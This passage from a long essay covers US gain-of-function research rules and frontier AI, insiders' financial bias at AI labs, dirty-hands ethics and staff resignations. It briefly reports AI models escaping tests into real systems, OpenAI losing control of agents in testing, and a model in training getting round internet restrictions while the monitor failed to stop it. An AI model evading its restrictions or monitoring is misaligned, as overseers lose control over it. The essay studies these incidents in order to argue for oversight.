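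The bioethicist Michael Selgelid wrote the ethical analysis for the government's review, published as *Gain-of-Function Research* in 2016. He treated the acceptability of an experiment as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks, how far researchers have reduced the risks, and whether the public has had a say. This is sensible, but a funding agency still has to either approve or reject each experiment.

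The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017 under new rules. A government panel now had to review the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them. The rules made the safer-substitute test official policy, since one condition for funding was that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

In May 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic had renewed suspicion of gain-of-function research, the White House announced that more studies would need special review. The new rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Lipsitch gave them an A minus, but he was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) wrote in The New York Times. Outsiders can't check whether reviewers were too lenient if they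 can't see what the reviewers approved.

These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition. Federal agencies may no longer fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must submit it to a new independent review body, which has about 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund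 it.

In some ways the new body is more independent than its predecessors. Its members may not have conflicts of interest, it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work needs no review. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body and make the final decision.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and that it would be better to fund safer facilities and better training. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads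 slowly and can be treated. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for over a decade, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive. The wording gives him good reason to think so, because the policy bans a category of research outright, but a footnote adds that the research's possible contribution to new medicines should be weighed against the harm.

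Agencies were supposed to send institutions detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, but none appears to have done so by early December. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The ban applies only to federal funding, and the government concedes it would need a new law to stop privately funded experiments.

### How AI compares

| | Gain-of-function research in the United States | Frontier AI |
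|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it? | Government panels since 2017, and under the 2026 policy a single body for all agencies | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who can stop it? | The government, by refusing to pay | The developer's leaders, or a judge if one of the current lawsuits succeeds |
| Are there rivals? | Laboratories abroad, and natural evolution | Several well-funded companies in more than one country |
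| Is there a safer substitute? | Often, for surveillance and vaccines | Often for safety research, but less clearly for defence against rivals' models |
| How large is the commercial stake? | Small: the 2014 pause affected 18 projects | Very large: up to $2 trillion for Anthropic alone |

The White House could stop the flu experiments in 2014 because it was paying for them. AI developers get their money from customers and investors, so a government that wanted the same power over them would need a licensing law. The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences bans funding for certain experiments on pathogens, but purely computational research remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves a country or organisation the government distrusts. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for work combining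 biology and AI, the policy only sets up a group to monitor developments.

Virologists can argue that nature will produce a pandemic virus even if they don't, much as developers of other technologies argue that someone else will build it. Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, and argued that the next one is far more likely to start outside a laboratory. But work in a Rotterdam laboratory does not speed up natural evolution, so most of the racing effect is missing. A laboratory that abstains may lose some prestige but not a market, which probably helps to explain why a voluntary pause could last a year. The unilateralist's curse still applies among laboratories, since a single one that underestimates the danger is enough to cause a pandemic.

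What counts as a safer substitute for building frontier AI depends on the developer's purpose. A weaker model may be enough for studying deception but useless for protecting people from a rival's more powerful system. For protection, the best substitute would be an agreement or a law that stops the rival from building that system. A developer that cites defence as its reason for building frontier AI should therefore also be working for such a limit.

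Reviewers of AI would also need an accident record. Lipsitch and Fouchier could argue about numbers because American laboratories had to report infections. Much of their disagreement came from gaps in those reports, which left unclear, for example, how many of the 2,044 laboratory-years were at biosafety level 3. California claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but the claim doesn't include the number of tests. Requiring every developer to report both failures and tests would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

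The flu dispute is a strong argument for making independent review a condition of taking such risks on other people's behalf. Two sides with relevant expertise read the same accident reports, yet their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 3 million, and the lower one came from the scientist whose own work was at stake. He was open about his stake and disclosed his funding and a patent, but disclosure could not correct his estimate, so someone without a stake had to check it.

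The American review body for pathogens has 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one, so a review need not take years. AI developers may still answer that they can't wait while their rivals keep training. A developer could let outsiders examine its risk estimate while it prepares the next training run, and promise beforehand not to start the run if they reject the estimate. If even a month's wait would put the developer too far behind, it should be able to show reviewers why. A law that made every developer wait would remove most of that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

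## Whether insiders can trust their own judgment

When a researcher at a frontier AI developer asks whether her work makes catastrophe less likely, she has strong reasons to hope that it does. If it doesn't, she may have to give up a fortune, a job she is proud of and the good opinion of her friends. Ron Fouchier also had a stake in his flu experiments when he estimated their danger, but far less money depended on his answer.

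### What insiders stand to lose

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This average is misleading because early employees hold so much. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that 600 employees have more than $100 million each and up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. Since 2,800 is about half the staff, a typical employee has roughly $10 million.

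Employees can't sell all their stock at once. According to Fore, those who aren't founders could sell up to 10 percent on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million in stock who sold all she could on the first day would still hold $9 million. If she then published a warning that cut the share price by 20 percent, she would lose $1.8 million.

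The stakes also grew quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before it filed to go public in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Its valuation rose by more than half during the months when AI staff were publicly calling for ways to slow down.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It was reportedly aiming for a valuation above $1 trillion, but Nolan wrote in September that the sale had slipped towards 2027. Its employees have still been able to sell their shares. Its stock awards average $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each (The Decoder, *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*).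 They could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, which rewarded people for staying. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more of employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion (Yicai, 2026, *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份*).

People can have a lot to lose without owning any stock. Sam Altman has no equity in OpenAI, but he would lose much of his influence if he decided the company should stop. One Anthropic employee wrote that equity biased them far less than their social environment, their stable and prestigious job, and the feeling of being in the know. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts much of the blame on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss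 double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe.

A sense of mission can make it even harder to change one's mind. An engineer who joined for the money can admit the work is harmful and still think the job was a good deal, but a colleague who gave up an academic career to make AI safe would also have to admit that the sacrifice was a mistake.

### Evidence from other fields

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how pay or status affects what AI staff believe about their own work. The best evidence comes from people with much less at stake.

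In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before they negotiated, each privately predicted what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When students knew their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than defendants', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle.

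The students all had the same evidence and a financial reason to judge it accurately. Most of the bias seems to have arisen as they read, because they gave more weight to whatever helped their side. This is worrying for an AI researcher who learned most of what she knows about the risks after joining a developer.

Insiders often respond to the charge of bias by disclosing their interests. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if they did not have to disclose this, and about $24 if they did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration,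 so their guesses rose from about $16.80 to $18.10. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. An employee of an AI company who discloses her stock is being honest, but her listeners still don't know how much to discount what she says.

Drug research suggests that commercial interests can affect results even when trained scientists do the work. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did about as well on most standard checks of quality. Companies may choose to test products that are more likely to work, but they can also get better results by comparing a new drug with a weak rival. Similarly, an AI developer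 could carry out a safety test flawlessly after choosing one that its model was likely to pass.

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people bring themselves to do harm, a process he called moral disengagement. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a worthy purpose, compare themselves with somebody worse, or give what they do a bland name. They may also blame their superiors, spread the responsibility among many people, play down the harm, or dehumanise or blame the victims. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo looked for these habits among 246 prison staff in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005). Members of execution teams showed the most disengagement, and staff who comforted the families showed the least. A survey like this can't show whether the job changed people or those who already thought this way were readier to take it.

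AI staff who say that a careless rival would do worse are using two of the habits on Bandura's list, since they cite a worthy purpose and compare themselves with someone worse. The list can help people notice which of their reasons need checking, but it can't show that any of them is false, because a rival may really be worse and some harms do serve a worthy purpose. A more revealing test is whether a reason ever leads someone to make a sacrifice. For example, a safety researcher who says she is there to restrain the company should be able to remember a time when she tried to restrain it.

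### Which belief is likely to be distorted

What AI staff say about the danger doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that they are paid too well to see it. Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction higher than the typical respondent did in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, and Samuel Marks has the impression that senior employees, who usually have more stock, are more worried than junior ones. If money made people deny the danger, we would expect the opposite.

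But insiders can believe in the danger without giving anything up, as long as they also believe that their own work reduces it. A high estimate of the risk can even make their work seem more important. In the break-even model, a careful developer's entry looks better if its rivals are more dangerous, if it is safer itself, and if it makes the others hurry less. An insider could be honest about the total risk and still be biased about these three things.

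The evidence that reaches insiders is one-sided too. A safety researcher sees the faults she fixes every week, but she may never find out that her company's latest release persuaded a rival to cut short its testing. Some convenient beliefs are also hard to check. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They may be right, but anyone who wanted to keep building more powerful models would hope this was true.

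*Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that researchers now justify their work by saying China will build superintelligence if they don't, a reason OpenAI's founders did not give when they started. This change is weak evidence of rationalisation, because China's AI companies are much stronger than they were in 2015 and the researchers may be responding to that. The evidence would be stronger if the same researchers showed no interest in a treaty with China.

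Critics have stakes of their own. Some sell books that predict extinction, and campaign groups raise money by warning of it. Someone who has argued for twenty years that AI will kill everyone would find it painful to be wrong. Someone who has resigned from a developer has a motive to believe that leaving was right. Most critics have far less money at stake than Anthropic's staff, but they may care just as much about what their friends think.

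Bias is a reason to give someone's word less weight, whichever side they are on, but it does not refute their arguments. If Joe Carlsmith asked people to take his word that Anthropic does more good than harm, his stock in the company would be a good reason to hesitate. But when he argues that Anthropic helps by publishing alignment research, anyone can look at what it has published and ask whether rivals use it.

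### How much an insider's word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks an insider's work is as likely to help as not. Suppose also that insiders call their work helpful 95 percent of the time when it is, and 70 percent of the time when it isn't. Out of 200 insiders, 100 do helpful work, and 95 of them say so. Of the 100 whose work doesn't help, 70 say it does. So 165 insiders call their work helpful, and 95 of them, or about 58 percent, are right. Hearing an insider call the work helpful should therefore raise the outsider's estimate only from 50 percent to about 58 percent.

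Insiders' testimony against their own work is much more informative than testimony in its favor. In the same example, only 5 of the insiders whose work helps would say it doesn't, compared with 30 of those whose work doesn't help. An outsider who hears an insider say their work doesn't help should lower their estimate that the work helps from 50 percent to about 14 percent. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever people seldom speak against their own work.

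Asking more insiders adds less than one might expect. If ten of them reached their opinions independently and all called their work helpful, the chance that it was would rise to about 95 percent. But ten colleagues who own the same stock and discuss the question with each other may all make the same mistake, and then their ten opinions are no better evidence than one. People who think the work is harmful also tend to leave or never join, so nearly all of those who remain would call it helpful whether or not it is.

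An insider can apply the same reasoning to herself by asking how likely she would be to feel this confident if her work were useless. She may have better evidence than any outsider, including evidence she can't make public. But she should at least be able to tell herself what it is, because her confidence adds very little to it.

Remedies for bias help outsiders if they reduce how often insiders call unhelpful work helpful. If a remedy cut that rate from 70 percent to 30 percent, an insider's favourable opinion would raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the work is helpful from 50 percent to 76 percent.

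### Refusing or donating the equity

In the essay explaining his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock fall, but he acknowledged that money might still distort his incentives. One reader asked why he was taking stock at all, arguing that someone who would be shaping Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe.

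Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He noted that stock could bias his judgment or give him a selfish reason to prefer a choice he knew was worse for the world. But he said it was too much money to turn down casually. He might donate some of it, and he also cared about his own freedom and security and about helping his family. He decided to accept the stock for the time being and give it up if his role or thinking changed. His answer is candid, but it postpones any decision to give up the stock until it has had time to influence him.

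The Anthropic employee who worried more about social pressure said in the discussion that when they argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money, they did not notice their own equity affecting them. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The lawsuit experiment supports this reply, because the students would have earned more by predicting accurately and so had no reason to misjudge the case on purpose.

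There are better arguments for keeping the stock. Equity makes up much of the pay at these companies, so if only safety researchers refused it, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Fewer good people might then choose safety work. Someone who holds stock may also be more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that the delay she wants will cost her money too. Holding stock probably makes her less persuasive to the public, since many people already suspect that talk of extinction is a sales pitch.

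A company could solve the problem of unequal pay by giving safety researchers the same total amount in cash. They would still fear losing their jobs, but they would no longer lose millions when they recommended delaying a model. The company would have to agree to this, however, and a new employee with other job offers is in the best position to ask for it.

Donating stock removes less of an insider's conflict of interest than it seems to. One employee said that Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar of stock that early employees donate, on up to half their equity. At that rate, charities would receive $40 million from an early employee's planned gift of $10 million in stock. If the share price fell 20 percent before she donated, the charities would receive $8 million less, so a generous person has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high. Anthropic's seven founders have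 pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. According to Fore, each holds about $19.9 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion.

Refusing a financial interest avoids these difficulties. One writer on AI safety turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Disclosure rules may encourage such refusals. In experiments published in 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it.

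### Exit terms, earlier views and outside reviewers

Another Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, wrote down beforehand what would make them quit. The list, which has grown as new issues have come up, includes severe or wilful violations of the company's safety policy. The employee also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. This rule is sensible because it deals with the bias directly and the employee adopted it before the money became so large.

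Even a written condition leaves room for interpretation. The same employee would leave if Anthropic abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The trust can elect and remove most of the company's directors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". A critic asked what the employee would do if the trust continued to exist but did little to restrain the company's leaders. The employee replied that it already provided meaningful oversight, but the critic thought public evidence suggested otherwise. When a condition is this hard to judge, an employee who wants to stay will be tempted to decide that it hasn't been met. She could instead give her list of conditions to a friend outside the industry and agree to accept the friend's verdict.

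When people publish their views before joining a company, everybody can compare their later statements with what they wrote. Carlsmith had set out his estimate of the risk and his support for restraint before he started at Anthropic. He also agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and said that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. He was right not to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something. If his views do move, readers can ask what new evidence persuaded him.

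Outside reviewers can help most if they are independent and somebody has to listen to them. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters other than the directors the trust elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, who have the most to lose from a halt, to overrule the trust together. He also expects Anthropic to accept evaluators who work inside the company. They would see far more than most outsiders do, but they could come to share its outlook.

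Reviewers also need funding, and many AI safety charities, including some that assess AI companies, may soon depend on donations from Anthropic's staff and founders. One critic predicts that groups calling for binding limits on developers will then grow more slowly than groups whose work suits the companies, without anyone planning it. The critic would consider this worry justified if, within five years, Anthropic's stock provides more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety charities and the groups that want binding limits have fallen behind. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for reviews out of a levy on every developer, so that no company could choose or dismiss its own reviewer.

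An employee can also try to reduce her bias, at no cost, by listing the weaknesses in her own position. In a later version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff found that telling students about self-serving bias did not change their own predictions, though it made them expect bias in their opponents. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, reducing the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 percent to 4 percent. An AI researcher could write down the best reasons to think her work makes catastrophe more likely, then show the list to someone who has left the company and ask what is missing.

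## Taking part with dirty hands, refusing, or leaving

A researcher who has applied these tests may conclude that her work lowers the risk of catastrophe but still wrongs the people it endangers, who never agreed to it. If she does it anyway, she may have what philosophers call dirty hands, which means doing what is best overall while still committing a wrong that calls for guilt or amends. She could instead refuse the work, or leave if she has already started.

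### The politician who orders torture

Michael Walzer gave the idea its modern form in his 1973 essay "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands". He imagines a politician who comes to power promising to end a long colonial war. When the politician reaches the colony's capital to open peace talks, rebels are bombing the city. His side has captured a rebel leader who probably knows the location of several bombs hidden in apartment buildings and set to explode within 24 hours. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured because people may die if he doesn't.

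Walzer thinks a good politician would give this order and would be guilty of a moral crime for giving it. A strong enough reason can override the rule against torture, but it does not cancel the rule. The politician has no excuse, since he knowingly chose to give the order. He has a justification, but it does not make him innocent. Walzer also thinks citizens should want leaders who feel this guilt, because a leader with no scruples would order torture too readily, and one who could never order it would let the bombs go off.

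Walzer then asks what should happen to such a person afterwards, and compares three writers' answers. Machiavelli taught that rulers must learn how not to be good, and that a good result excuses a bad act. His successful ruler wins glory and, as far as the reader can tell, is never troubled by what he did. Max Weber, in a 1919 lecture on politics as a vocation, described a tragic leader who knowingly puts his soul at risk. Walzer takes this answer more seriously, but objects that the leader's suffering is entirely private, so he alone decides how much to suffer.

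Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian revolutionaries who killed a grand duke in 1905. They think the killing is both necessary and inexcusable, and they accept execution as punishment. Walzer compares them to people who openly break a law for reasons of conscience and then accept the penalty. He finds this answer the most attractive because it makes us think about which penalty would fit the wrong, but he admits that there is rarely anyone to impose one on a politician.

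### Whether an act can be both right and wrong

Many philosophers think Walzer's position is incoherent. They argue that if ordering the torture was the best thing the politician could do, then it was right, and nobody can be guilty of doing what is right. Kai Nielsen argued in "There Is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands" (1996) that a politician who chooses the lesser evil does nothing wrong. He may feel guilty, as most decent people would, but that doesn't mean he is guilty.

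Walzer's defenders can reply that what the politician should do and whom he wrongs by doing it are separate questions. Suppose you promise to drive a friend to the airport, then break the promise to take an injured neighbour to hospital. You were right to break it, but you owe your friend an apology and perhaps the taxi fare, neither of which you would owe to a stranger who missed the same flight. The tortured man has a far stronger complaint than your friend, and saving lives does not remove it.

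This removes the contradiction, though a critic could still say that the politician is left with a debt rather than guilt. The disagreement matters less than it seems for someone deciding how to act, because both sides can accept that the politician owes the man something.

A careful developer may not have dirty hands at all. If, as Oberdiek argues, people have a right only against unjustified risks, a developer that lowers the risk of catastrophe may wrong nobody. On Hansson's view, it may wrong people even while making them safer, because it exposes them to danger outside any fair system of risk-taking. If its work raises the risk, the developer has simply done wrong, and calling this a case of dirty hands would make its conduct sound more justified than it was.

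### What dirty hands would demand of founders and staff

Walzer's politician acts in the name of citizens who can vote him out, whereas nobody elected the founders of AI companies. But Walzer accepts that people can get their hands dirty in private life too. He thinks the problem is sharpest in politics because politicians claim to act for others while also serving themselves, and because they rule over people and use violence. Founders don't use violence, but they claim to act for everyone, may become billionaires by doing so, and make decisions that affect people who have no say in them.

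The idea therefore applies to founders too, but it requires more of them than of the politician. The bombs were already in place when he arrived, while a founder may have helped start the race that now makes building seem necessary. The money founders make also matters. It doesn't prove bad faith, since politicians gain from power too, but people can't fully make amends for a wrong while keeping what they earned from it.

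Candour would mean telling the people exposed to the danger what the company believes about it, including failures the company could have kept quiet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software developer paddo (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei's reply was candid, but it also resembles Weber's answer, in that the leader acknowledges the danger and decides for himself what to do about it.

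Regret is hard to observe, but someone who regrets having to build a technology should welcome anything that removes the need. If a founder looks troubled in interviews and then lobbies against a limit that would bind every company, we have reason to doubt the regret.

Camus's answer implies that someone else should decide what amends are owed. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their equity is generous, but they will choose the recipients and remain billionaires. They would come closer to the example of Camus's assassins by supporting a law that made executives personally liable for breaking safety commitments. The justification itself also requires them to be ready to stop, since the politician may not go on torturing the prisoner once someone has found the bombs.

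Junior staff have fewer obligations because they have less say in what the company does. A researcher can't make her company candid, but she can refuse to sign a safety report she thinks is misleading. She can also save money so that she can afford to leave.

### Norbert Wiener's refusal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. After the war, an engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic published his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent. He thought scientists who worked on such weapons ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He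 said he would publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener's refusal probably did little to slow the missiles. He told the engineer that the paper belonged to the government and that he was free to ask for it there. A year later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener conceded that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control, and that trying to would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Careful AI developers start from almost exactly the same premise and conclude that they should build AI. Wiener instead concluded that he should help the public understand where the work was leading, and confine his own research to fields far from war and exploitation. In 1949 he wrote to warn Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that automatic factories could put his members out of work.

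Critics often accuse people who abstain of only keeping their own hands clean. In Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, a Communist leader makes a similar charge when he tells a young idealist that nobody can govern innocently. On this view, someone who could lower the risk of catastrophe but refuses to do the work cares more about their own purity than about other people's lives.

The charge of self-indulgence is unfair to people who refuse because of what the work would do to others. A man who won't torture a prisoner is usually thinking about the prisoner. Bernard Williams, who invented George the reluctant chemist, argued in a later essay that a self-indulgent person is thinking about how he looks acting on a conviction rather than about the matter at hand. People who join AI companies can be self-indulgent too, if they are attracted by the picture of themselves saving the world.

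The charge is stronger against someone who refuses and then does nothing else about the danger. An engineer who turns down a frontier developer, takes a job in online advertising and never mentions AI again has avoided contributing to the harm, but if she could have reduced it with little sacrifice, she has failed in a different duty. Wiener did better, because he used the time and credibility he had kept to warn people.

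### Kokotajlo, Coxon and Robinson

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AI that could match people at most tasks. At the time, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, or some 85 percent of his family's wealth.

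After Vox reported on these terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo kept the fortune he had risked. This is the clearest change that any of these departures produced. It made leaving safer for others but had no obvious effect on how OpenAI builds models. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI employees published a letter asking companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.

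When Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, he stopped doing capabilities research. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He gave up his Anthropic stock, which would have begun to vest two months later. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it but felt they had to win the race.

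In an interview, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he predicted that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what a well-placed employee feared, but it didn't expose any misconduct at Anthropic.

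ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Gold and colleagues point out that his warning was not new. It probably spread so far because senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic confirmed it.

By the end of September, Amodei had published his plan and AI executives had signed a pledge with President Trump to adopt more safety measures. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) describes the pledge as non-binding and apparently written in a hurry. Coxon deserves only part of the credit for the plan and the pledge, because pressure for a slowdown was already growing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems.

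David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's policy on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

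His essay included details that outsiders could follow up. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. He also described how a model in training got round its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. OpenAI could answer the complaint about expertise by hiring such people, and anyone could check whether it had.

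Robinson gave up his job, but there is no sign that he gave up any shares. According to 爱范儿, some readers on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. A commenter on the forum Hacker News mocked him for speaking freely about AI only after he had made enough money from it. Others replied that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make a speaker's claims false. Disclosure would still be useful, and it would be a small burden for people like Robinson.

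OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. That week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed the company's safety tests. Nothing connects this decision to Robinson. It weakens his criticism somewhat, because it shows that failed tests can stop a launch.

### The July 2026 letter

The largest attempt to speak out from inside frontier AI companies was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than 1,300 of their employees had signed by September. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. News reports such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request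 by reporting that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development.

The signers said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Most employees risked little by signing because their bosses had signed too, so each signature is weaker evidence of conviction. Some went further in personal comments. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that "we must coordinate to slow down".

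John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That is probably the statement's main value. When each company expects its rivals to keep racing, a public list of r、ival leaders who want a way to slow down gives it some reason to think that an offer to coordinate would succeed. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Signers with the authority to begin that work have less excuse for waiting than junior staff do.

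In July Altman said that companies might have to slow down, and in September Anthropic said that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to pace releases. But Gold and colleagues found that regulation was still far off. The signers had helped make it respectable for AI companies to discuss a slowdown, but they had not yet obtained one.

### Leaving, keeping quiet or objecting

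| Course | What it costs | What it can achieve | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | Salary and unvested stock | Ends the person's own contribution | The company hires a replacement and nobody learns why the person left |
| Leave and speak | The same, and perhaps future jobs in the industry | Warns the public and encourages colleagues to confirm it | Works once, and what the person knows soon goes out of date |
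| Stay and keep quiet | Little money, but perhaps self-respect | Keeps access, and allows useful safety work | Looks the same as agreeing, and the right moment to speak may never come |
| Stay and object | Goodwill, promotion and possibly the job | Can change a decision before it does harm | Managers listen politely and carry on |

Leaving quietly achieves the least, as Rotblat found when he had to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. A vague public statement is only a little better, because it gives colleagues and regulators little to act on. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but did not say why he was leaving.

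Leaving can also intensify the race between AI developers. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic created one of its strongest competitors. Someone who leaves in protest and then founds or joins another frontier developer should estimate, as carefully as anyone else, how much that move intensifies the race.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when it is easy to leave an organisation, those who care most about its quality may go first, and it then loses its best critics. But an employee who stays to prevent something worse will never find a good time to leave, because staying seems more important as the danger grows. Hirschman saw this in officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the American government.

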